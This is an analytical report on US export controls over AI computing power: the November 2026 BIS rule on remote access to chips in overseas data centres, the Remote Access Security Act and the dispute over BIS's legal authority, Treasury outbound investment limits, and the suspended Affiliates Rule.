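BIS will decide applications case by case, considering American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. This standard is harsher than the one for Saudi Arabia and most others in groups D:1 and D:4, where applications have a presumption of approval. Singapore, a close American security partner, now has a less favourable position on paper than Saudi Arabia. This seems to be because most of the recent reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies went through Southeast Asia. The review factors also give each government a reason to tighten its own rules, because its companies' licences depend partly on how BIS rates it.

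No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must report to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, any further users, the final destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will learn from these reports, for example, how many controlled chips Microsoft or Google receives in Johor each month.

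The exemption covers only this requirement. An American cloud company can bring 10,000 B200s into Malaysia without a licence, but like any other company it needs one to rent 400 of them to a restricted company. Section 744.24 does not restrict a Malaysian or Singaporean company without Chinese customers, but that company must wait for permission to buy even one H100.

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that the rule hits firms with Chinese tenants hardest, followed by traders who buy chips in Singapore and ship them on, and "anyone who wants to own their own chips", including telecoms companies and research institutes. A university that rents from an American cloud will be affected much less. The exemption makes sense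 as security policy if American companies are easier to supervise, and the monthly reports help with that. It also suits an administration that wants other countries to use American cloud services. The advantage may not last, because President Trump has recently talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear what policy might follow.

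BIS also warned governments that it will be "actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with restrictions on imports from them, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the American export-control system, or action against particular companies, including Entity List designations. The warning applies to every country, including allies. BIS did not define what counts as tolerating evasion, so it could treat a government that lacks the staff to inspect data centres the same way as one that knowingly allows evasion.

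### Reactions

Beijing objected the day after BIS released the rule. The Ministry of Commerce expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of American law to dealings between other countries. The complaint about jurisdiction has some force, since a Norwegian operator may now need Washington's permission to serve a Chinese customer on servers it owns. The American answer is that the operator bought the chips knowing that their use came with conditions, but that is less convincing for chips delivered before the conditions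 existed.

Both ministries argued that the rule broke an understanding between the two countries' leaders. Washington had been holding off on new technology restrictions in return for Chinese critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). BIS issued the rule days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, and the two countries' trade truce was due to expire in January. Investors expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. On 17 November, shares in MiniMax fell by as much as 6.5 per cent and shares in Z.AI by as much as 6.8 per cent, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by up to 9 per cent.

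The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that without the rule, rented data centres overseas would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, compared with 7 per cent from smuggling. If that is roughly right, the rule targets a much larger source of computing power than the smuggling cases that prompted it. However, the estimate is a forecast that includes rentals that had not yet happened.

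John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the rule closed "dangerous export control loopholes". Rush Doshi, who worked on China at the National Security Council under President Biden, attributed the rule to the scandal over Jensen Huang (VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused the Commerce Department of having done too little to keep advanced chips from China.

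Malaysia has the most at stake of the five countries and has chosen to cooperate. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction". But Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry was asking Washington about licensing and services to third parties, and would notify the country's 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an answer. Later in November it was still waiting, and Johari reminded operators that the rule already applied to them. His ministry had no details of the operators' customers in China.

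After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November, Malaysia began preparing an advisory for data centres, Tan reported the next day. It has pledged to tell operators not to host the blacklisted firms, lease them space or provide them with services. Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and talking to American officials, and that it wanted legitimate businesses to keep access to advanced technology, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

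Investors reacted more negatively to the rule than ministers did. On 17 November two Malaysian companies that profit from data-centre construction, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each lost nearly 20 per cent of their share price, and YTL Power, Nvidia's local partner, lost almost 10 per cent. Lenders and investors have been reassessing projects in Johor that rely on Chinese demand (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The bank CIMB estimates that Malaysia's GDP growth could be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027 in the worst case, with six months of disruption to data centres and a quarter of the capacity under construction postponed (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). That loss would be modest for an economy that grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but individual projects face a more immediate problem. Hendrichs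 expects delays of months for new ones, because lenders will not release money until borrowers can say when the chips will arrive.

Nvidia has had its server builders halt shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, while law firms have concentrated on what the rule leaves unclear. Morrison Foerster says companies should raise the threshold and the method of adding up computing power with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The rule already binds everyone, so an operator with Chinese tenants may have less than a month after comments close to meet its own deadline of 17 February, and BIS may not have answered by then.

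## The Remote Access Security Act and the dispute over legal authority

BIS draws its power over exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which does not mention remote access. Since 2024 Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would add it, and BIS supported the bill. In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access without waiting for Congress to pass it. If ECRA did not already give BIS the power to do this, parts of the November rule may be unlawful.

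### What the bill would add

ECRA requires the president to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under American jurisdiction, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. It also covers Americans' support for a short list of foreign programmes, such as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and military intelligence. Renting out computing power is not on the list. The bill would add remote access by foreigners to the categories of activity that ECRA covers.

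H.R. 2683, the House-passed version of the U.S. *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item through a network connection from somewhere other than the item's location. This would cover a developer in Shenzhen who logs in to H100 chips in Johor, Malaysia, but not the Chinese engineers who reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, at least while they worked inside the data centre.

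The bill would also add remote access to ECRA's provisions on licensing, enforcement and penalties. BIS could then require a licence for a rental without having to identify an export or transfer. But the bill would not itself restrict any rental. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items and countries they cover and when a company needs a licence.

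The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. The 2024 text covered only items on the Commerce Control List, where BIS describes sensitive products individually. The 2026 House text covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary American laptops.

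### The serious-risk finding and the penalties

Under the House text, BIS could control remote access to an item only after the Secretary of Commerce found that its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Because this finding concerns the item's use, the Secretary could apparently make a single finding for all chips of the H100's class instead of investigating each customer. Baker McKenzie infers from the requirement for a finding that some cloud services might not face restrictions. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, including the risk they address and their economic effect, but the committees could not veto the regulations.

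The bill extends ECRA's existing penalties to remote access and sets no new fines. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS could also ban an offender from using controlled items remotely or giving others access to them. A Malaysian cloud company and its Chinese tenant could therefore both face penalties.

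The House definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", and another sentence preserves the higher standard of proof for crimes. Read literally, the quoted phrase describes the foreign user's state of mind, not the provider's, so it is unclear how BIS would treat a provider that checked a customer carefully but received false answers.

### The narrower Senate text

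Republican senators Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons introduced S. 3519, the *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in December 2025. Their bill would give BIS much less power than the House version.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
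| Connection | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service only |
| User's location | Anywhere away from the item | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Required finding | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | 10 years after enactment |

The most important difference may be the finding. The Senate text gives examples of serious risk, including training an AI model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, using tools designed for cyber attacks, and conducting surveillance to undermine human rights. The phrase "has demonstrated" suggests that the Secretary would need evidence that something like this had already happened. That evidence would be hard to get because cloud companies often cannot see what their tenants are training.

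The November rule covers companies headquartered in any D:5 country or Macau, but the Senate text covers only four countries and would give BIS no express power over rentals to a company from Belarus or Venezuela. The text does cover foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the four countries. It also covers any "person subject to the jurisdiction of" one of the four governments, which might or might not include a Chinese citizen living in Berlin.

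### Which cloud services should count

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recognises two kinds of cloud service besides infrastructure as a service. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer supplies programs and data while the provider manages the machines. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses the provider's finished application, such as a chatbot.

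The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text is too narrow because it covers only infrastructure, and a company could train the same model on a managed platform. The text would apply if a Shenzhen developer rented 1,000 H100s and ran its own training software on them, but not if the developer sent its code and data to a platform that ran the job on the same chips. A cloud company could therefore avoid the law by offering its servers as a managed service.

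IAPS recommends extending the Act to platform services, including any that let customers develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model, while still limiting it to items on the Commerce Control List. The recommendation is persuasive for training, because whether a model is trained on infrastructure or a platform doesn't affect how dangerous it is. But "operate" is broad enough to cover a Chinese retailer running a small customer-service model on a platform, although BIS could leave such uses unregulated.

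The House text appears to cover finished software, which could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. IAPS notes that the Secretary of Commerce has already sent a letter telling Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The Secretary relied on controls on military intelligence. It was unclear whether the letter covered people who used the models online without receiving the weights, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. IAPS suggests that Congress could use the bill to define BIS's power over finished software, instead of leaving the executive branch to rely on authorities that do not fit AI models.

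The House text would also give BIS considerable discretion. Someone in Paris asking an American chatbot for a recipe and a Chinese laboratory training a large model could both be using controlled chips through the internet, and only the Secretary's finding and BIS's regulations would distinguish the two cases. Crowell's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which for nearly twenty years has been based on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export.

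### BIS's theory of its own power

BIS argues that it can act without the bill because it regulates chips and their uses, and the rental service only determines which chips need a licence.

Under ECRA, a change in an item's end use counts as an in-country transfer, and American regulators have long based licence requirements on end use. When BIS blocks the sale of a machine tool to a missile factory, it controls the tool rather than the manufacture of missiles. On this theory, giving restricted companies large amounts of computing power is another restricted end use, and a data centre that later takes on such customers makes an in-country transfer of its chips.

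The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the control as "a logical extension of existing controls", because suppliers already needed a licence to send the chips to those companies directly. The theory has some precedent. In its 2009 opinion, BIS treated computing as a service but confirmed that it could restrict who used an exported computer as a condition of the export. In May 2025 it warned that starting to use chips already abroad to train AI models for military use could count as an in-country transfer.

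### The objections

WilmerHale writes that the rule "appears to assert an expansion" of BIS's authority, because it has the agency regulating a service that foreigners provide. BIS's theory is weakest when only the tenant changes. Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a Norwegian company that writes advertisements with AI, then rents the same chips to a Chinese company for the same work. Under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, the operator is still the chips' end user and still uses them to provide a service. BIS therefore has to argue that the customer's identity is part of the end use. That argument is easier to accept when the new tenant does military work than when it differs from the old one only in where its parent is headquartered.

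ECRA's structure supports the objection. Congress named the activities it wanted BIS to control beyond the movement and use of items, and it applied that power only to Americans. The November rule can require a Norwegian operator to get a licence before it serves a Chinese customer, even when no American is involved in the rental.

BIS's support for the bill makes it harder for the agency to argue that it already has authority over remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS campaigned for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the law. McCormick said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors use advanced chips remotely to train AI models. But McCormick was arguing for the bill, and agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have, to avoid lawsuits. Courts usually give little weight to Congress's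 failure to pass a bill.

These objections are weaker against the licence requirement for new shipments, since ECRA plainly covers exports and BIS has often controlled them by end use. They are stronger against the requirement for data centres that already have the chips, especially where a data centre simply continues to serve an existing tenant. That may be why BIS threatens operators that already have the chips only with "future export restrictions", which it could impose through its ordinary power over shipments.

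### The claim about past rentals

BIS also claims that some rentals required licences before November 2026. It bases this on the headquarters test it adopted in 2023, which requires a licence for controlled chips "for an entity" that is a restricted company. Holland & Knight quotes the preamble to the November rule, in which BIS wrote that the test "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments that such a company receives. BIS reads "for" as including "on behalf of". On this reading, a supplier needed a licence if the restricted company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or if it was the data centre's "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user".

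There is a reasonable argument for part of this. The word "for" can mean "on behalf of", and BIS adopted the 2023 test partly because Chinese companies were using data centres abroad. If a Singaporean cloud company bought a cluster at ByteDance's request, and ByteDance chose and paid for it, it would be fair to say the cloud company bought the chips for ByteDance.

The 50 per cent test is harder to defend. The phrase "for an entity" contains no percentage, and BIS said when it adopted the phrase that it was still considering how to regulate rentals. BIS's May 2025 warning to suppliers also applied only to training for weapons or military intelligence. If a tenant using more than half a data centre had already needed a licence, the purpose of that tenant's training would not have mattered. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review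 describes the position as retroactive.

It is also unclear how to measure 50 per cent. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia might be all of their owner's chips but only a tenth of those in the building. The preamble wording that Holland & Knight quotes does not specify whether to measure a tenant's share when the supplier ships the chips or over the life of the contract.

BIS advises that "entities in violation of this requirement should submit a voluntary self disclosure". If BIS's reading of the law is right, a server maker that sold $50 million of servers to an Indonesian operator in 2024, knowing that one Shanghai company would use all of them, could face a civil fine of up to $100 million. NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog reports that BIS updated its penalty guidelines in September 2024 to encourage disclosure. Under those guidelines, disclosing a violation reduces the penalty, while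 deliberately hiding a significant one can increase it. But a company that discloses also gives investigators evidence of conduct that a court might find lawful. BIS would get contracts and customers' names without having to defend its reading in court.

Data centres that already have the chips may not be able to rely on BIS's May 2026 assurance that genuine operators could keep using them. Crowell's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes that assurance as applying "on the basis of this guidance". The guidance concerned buyers with restricted parent companies, so operators cannot be certain that the assurance covers problems with their tenants.

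### What a court would have to decide

ECRA exempts BIS's decisions under the law from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal regulations. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington considered a challenge by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had placed on the Entity List. It held that a challenger who cannot sue under that Act must show that the agency clearly exceeded its powers. An operator that sued over the November rule before BIS penalised the operator would have to meet that demanding standard.

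A company could have a better chance if it waited for BIS to fine or prosecute it and then argued that the rule was invalid. A court would have to decide whether serving a new tenant changes a chip's end use under ECRA. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret most statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. Judges might still give weight to BIS's experience and to the national-security context.

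The claim about past rentals is different because it concerns BIS's reading of its own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to such a reading only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the agency has reached a considered judgement that does not unfairly surprise the people it regulates. A server maker could point to BIS's 2023 statements and argue that it had no fair warning. That seems to be the strongest defence, though it would not help a company whose customer was really a purchasing agent.

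These cases may never reach a judge, because Nvidia and its server builders depend on BIS for licences and have good reason not to sue it. The rule also has an effect without a court ruling, since suppliers stopped shipping to Southeast Asia within days.

### What enactment would change

If Congress enacted either text, BIS would have a much firmer basis for controlling future rentals. It could require licences for access to chips in Virginia, which the November rule does not cover, because the bill does not require the chips to leave the United States. It could also limit how much computing a customer uses over time, or require the customer to get a licence covering its rentals from several operators. Those measures are hard to justify under a theory that depends on a change in the use of particular chips.

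BIS would probably still have to reissue parts of the rule and make the serious-risk finding. In the November rule, it wrote that advanced computing power could support military and intelligence activities that "could threaten" national security. That wording is close to the House standard but may not meet the Senate's "has demonstrated" standard.

Neither text applies to past rentals or declares that BIS already had the power to control them. A company accused over a 2024 sale could cite the new law as evidence that BIS lacked authority before it passed. BIS would reply that Congress was only clarifying the law, as IAPS describes the bill, and that BIS's claim about past sales concerns exports, which ECRA already covers.

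### The defence bill

S. 3519 went to the Senate Banking Committee. In January, Baker McKenzie doubted that the House bill was politically important enough to get ordinary debate in the Senate. The alternative was to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In June, Lawler (2026) offered the House text as an amendment in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The House passed its defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* does not list remote access among the bill's technology provisions.

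On 2 December The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that described the Remote Access Security Act alongside three other chip bills. Two days later Eastland reported that congressional leaders and the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had agreed to put those three in the final defence package:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules.
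- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have location tracking or inventory monitoring.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict the chipmaking equipment that their companies sell to China, and would direct the administration to impose American controls on those sales after a period of negotiation.

The Remote Access Security Act was not among them, but some of its substance may have been included. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act contains provisions, backed by McCormick, to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Senator Jim Banks had got that act into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The leaders had not released the final text when Eastland wrote, so it was not clear whether the provisions amend ECRA to give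 BIS general power over remote access or only order a particular restriction. A general power would settle much of the dispute over future rentals, but a narrow order might leave doubts about the rest of the November rule.

Both houses must still pass the defence bill and President Trump must sign it. Nvidia and the White House got a chip measure removed from last year's bill, and Nvidia warned in July that remote-access legislation could have "a material impact on our business". The Remote Access Security Act itself will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts these at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Since both parties support the bill, the change of majority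 is more likely to delay it than to stop it.

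## Limits on joint ventures, research cooperation and investment with adversary states

Export controls restrict chips and, since November 2026, some of the ways foreign data centres may use them. They do not generally stop an American from buying into a Chinese AI company or starting a new one with a Chinese partner. In January 2025 the US Treasury began to restrict such deals through its outbound investment programme. An older system screens foreign investment in the United States. Both matter for data centres, because a Chinese firm might co-own one in Malaysia with an American fund, or own one outright in Virginia.

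### The deals the Treasury restricts

President Biden ordered the outbound investment programme in August 2023 under IEEPA, the emergency law behind the customer-identification proposal. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), known as part 850, binds American citizens and permanent residents, companies formed under American law, and anyone in the United States. It covers deals involving Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. It prohibits some of these deals and requires others to be reported to the Treasury within 30 days of completion.

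The Treasury does not review deals one by one, so investors must work out for themselves which category a deal falls into. When the rule came out, a mistake could cost an investor $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The Treasury can also force an investor to sell.

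The rule applies to an American who:

- buys shares in a covered company, or debt that can become shares;
- lends to one on terms that bring a share of the profits or a seat on the board;
- buys or builds operations in China that will do restricted work;
- enters a joint venture with a Chinese partner;
- puts money into a foreign fund that is likely to invest in Chinese companies in the three sectors, if the fund then does so.

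Technology licences, consulting and procurement contracts fall outside the rule unless the parties use them to evade it. Selling chips or renting computing power to a Chinese company is therefore not an investment.

Under the Treasury's rule, a company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in China, or if the Chinese government controls it. It also counts if Chinese people or companies together hold at least 50 per cent of its equity, its votes or the voting power on its board. The BIS headquarters test depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are based and sets no ownership percentage. The Treasury's rule can therefore apply to a Malaysian company that is not Chinese under the BIS test.

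### What counts as a joint venture

Part 850 defines dozens of terms, but not "joint venture". Its joint-venture clause covers a venture "wherever located" that an American forms with a Chinese partner, if the American knows that the venture will do restricted work or plans to. The clause therefore applies to ventures in Johor as well as in Shanghai.

The clause also sets no minimum stake for the Chinese partner. An American who founds an AI company with a Chinese firm that takes 10 per cent has entered a joint venture with a Chinese partner, but the rule generally permits an American to buy shares in the same company a year later because it is only 10 per cent Chinese.

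Because "joint venture" is not defined, it is unclear whether two firms that pool their engineers under a contract, without creating a new company, have formed one. The Treasury's exclusion of licensing and consulting contracts suggests that they usually have not, which would leave most research partnerships outside the programme.

### The thresholds for AI and supercomputers

An investment in a Chinese company is restricted only if the company does one of the listed kinds of work. These are the ones most relevant to computing power:

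| Work | Deal prohibited | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Developing an AI system, by training compute | More than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 using mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations |
| Developing an AI system, by purpose | Intended for, or designed only for, military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Designed for those uses among others, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots |
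| Developing, installing, selling or producing a supercomputer | At least 100 petaflops in double precision or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet | None |
| Designing chips | At or above BIS's most strictly controlled class | All other chips |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and single and double precision refer to 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 67 trillion single-precision calculations per second, so about 3,000 of them reach 200 petaflops. That many would easily fit within the volume limit, which is equivalent to a room of 4,160 square feet with a ten-foot ceiling. One hall of a mid-sized AI data centre can therefore be a supercomputer under the rule.

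The training thresholds are higher relative to the computing power Chinese companies rent. At a realistic speed, the 758 H100s that would exceed BIS's limit on remote access perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. An American could invest in a Chinese company that trained a model with that much computing but would have to notify the Treasury. Reaching 10^25 operations in the same time would take about 3,700 H100s.

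The Treasury adds up the compute used for every component of a model. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the operations used to train both count. A Chinese start-up with few chips could therefore exceed 10^25 operations by training on the outputs of a large American model, but an investor would seldom know how much compute was used to train the original.

The list is weakest on data centres. It does not include renting out computing power, and the Treasury's FAQs state that buying a listed item does not by itself count as doing the listed work. A Chinese-owned data centre comes under the rule if it installs a supercomputer or develops its own AI, but not because of the AI models its tenants train.

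### What an investor must know, and what is exempt

Most of the duties depend on what the investor knew or had "reason to know". The Treasury judges investors by what they would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". It considers the questions they asked, the contractual assurances they sought, the public records and commercial databases they checked, and whether they ignored warning signs such as evasive answers. A written assurance from the Chinese company helps but does not guarantee protection.

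Investors do not have to monitor a company after investing in it. If a Chinese maker of accounting software starts training large models two years after an American bought in, the investment generally remains lawful, provided the investor had no reason to expect the change. An investor who later learns that a deal was covered when it was made has 30 days to report it.

The main exceptions cover:

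- shares that trade publicly, and American index and mutual funds;
- stakes of up to $2 million as a passive partner in a fund, or larger ones if the fund promises in its contract not to use the money for covered deals;
- an American company's support for its own foreign subsidiary's existing work;
- buying out all the Chinese owners, if the company is no longer covered afterwards.

The exceptions for shares and fund stakes do not apply if the investor gets more than the usual protections of a minority shareholder. The Treasury can also exempt a deal if doing so is in the national interest.

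### The 2025 statute and the proposed replacement

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, giving the outbound investment programme a basis in statute for seven years. Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that the Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, and high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors. The Act may also extend the programme to companies under the "direction or control" of Chinese firms or Communist Party members, even where they own less than half. Congress provided $150 million a year for two years to run the programme, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Outbound Investment Goes Hypersonic* (2025).

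The Act changes nothing until the Treasury issues new regulations. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) gives the deadline as 13 March 2027. The Treasury published its proposal on 26 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. Part 850 stays in force in the meantime. Lawyers disagree about whether the new part 851 will then replace it. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes part 851 as a replacement, while National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) predicts that both parts will be in force.

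The biggest change would be to remove the compute thresholds for AI, so that the Treasury would prohibit American investment in any AI system that a covered company develops, however small. Torys' *Retooled US Outbound Investment Rules Under The COINS Act* (2026) concludes that this would in effect ban investment in most Chinese AI companies. The prohibition would also cover companies that build products on someone else's model, if the product "enhances or extends" what the model can do, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). Removing the thresholds would avoid the gradual loosening of any fixed threshold, but it would also treat a Chinese company with a homework app the same as one training a frontier model.

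Venezuela would drop out, because the Act named it only under Nicolás Maduro's government, which no longer exists. That would leave five countries, compared with 22 in BIS's group D:5. Torys expects the added countries to matter little, since sanctions already block most business with them. The Treasury would also cover biotechnology, exempt some bank lending and underwriting, and offer investors confidential, non-binding advice on whether a deal is prohibited.

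### Whether the investment limits achieve much

The Treasury's justification concerns expertise more than money. It targets investments likely to bring "both capital and intangible benefits", such as managerial help, contacts and credibility. The exception for publicly traded shares fits this reasoning, because someone who buys Alibaba shares on an exchange pays the previous owner and gives Alibaba no advice. Some members of Congress still want to restrict such holdings, arguing that they support Chinese firms in strategic sectors. The objection has some merit, because a rising share price makes it cheaper for a company to raise new money.

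American business groups support a narrow programme but warn that foreign firms could take over business that Americans lose in China. To address this, the Act directs the executive branch to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. Until they do, a Gulf or Singaporean fund not under American control can make investments that American funds cannot.

The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, or about five a month. That figure is hard to interpret because it leaves out deals that investors abandoned or restructured, and those changes would be the programme's main effect if it works.

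The programme is a minor tool for controlling access to computing power. Chinese developers are mainly short of advanced chips, which a company can rent with money from any source. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia depended on a Singaporean cloud company and its banks, and neither needed an American shareholder.

### Research cooperation and conditions on partnerships

Joint research falls mostly outside both systems. The EAR do not control the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish, and part 850 covers investments. On 29 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would prohibit Americans from doing AI research and development in China or with Chinese companies and institutions,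 investing in Chinese AI, and importing AI technology from China or exporting it there.

Congress has not enacted the bill, which had no threshold of compute or capability and so could have applied to an American professor writing a paper on crop diseases with a colleague in Beijing. Supporters of decoupling argue that American know-how has helped build a rival's industry. Decoupling would harm both sides, though, because Chinese laboratories publish much of the world's AI research and American researchers learn from working with them. The House included a narrower measure, the SAFE Research Act, in its 2025 defence bill. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborated with institutions tied to foreign adversaries, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

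Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a company that takes federal money to build a chip factory may not knowingly engage in joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" on sensitive products. If it does, the government can reclaim the whole award. The condition applies to chipmakers such as Intel, but not to the data centres that buy their products.

No published chip rule now in force bars a data centre from having a joint venture or research partnership with a company from an arms-embargoed country. The Diffusion Rule came closest, with a requirement to report such ventures. The US government has instead used negotiation to get companies to cut such ties, as when G42 sold its Chinese holdings.

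The administration may extend that approach to investors. In a February 2025 memorandum, the president promised investors from friendly countries a faster route to investing in the United States if they avoided partnerships with foreign adversaries. The Treasury asked for comments a year later in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Such a condition could reach further than a ban on particular deals, because an investor might give up a Chinese partner in Singapore to get faster approval in Texas.

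### The 50 per cent rule for affiliates of listed companies

Until September 2025, the restrictions on a company on BIS's Entity List did not apply to its subsidiaries if they were separate legal entities that BIS had not named. A listed company could therefore set up a new company and keep buying through it. BIS closed this route with its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. According to the Federal Register, the same restrictions now automatically apply to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies, alone or together.

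According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent bring a third company under the 50% rule. A listed company that owns only 40 per cent does not, even if it appoints most of the directors. American companies are exempt whoever owns them. If the listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if the owner subject to them has the smaller stake, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

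The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. At a summit in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend it, and China agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after which it was to return automatically. In September 2026 the two governments extended their truce by two months, and on 5 November BIS extended the suspension to match. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason and did not say whether it would change the rule before bringing it back.

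Exporters' duties during the suspension are somewhat unclear. The rule had added a red flag for cases where an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of its customer but does not know how much. Crowell & Moring says exporters must still resolve that doubt. However, the Federal Register notice suspended all the rule's changes, including those to the part of the EAR that contains BIS's red flags.

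Exporters mainly complain that checking a customer's name against a list would no longer be enough. They would have to trace the customer's owners, often through several countries, and add up the stakes. BIS can reply that it copied the test from the Treasury's sanctions office, whose similar rule American companies have followed for years. BIS also expected the suspension to spare companies only 245 licence applications in a year. That seems few, but many sellers would drop a doubtful customer rather than apply.

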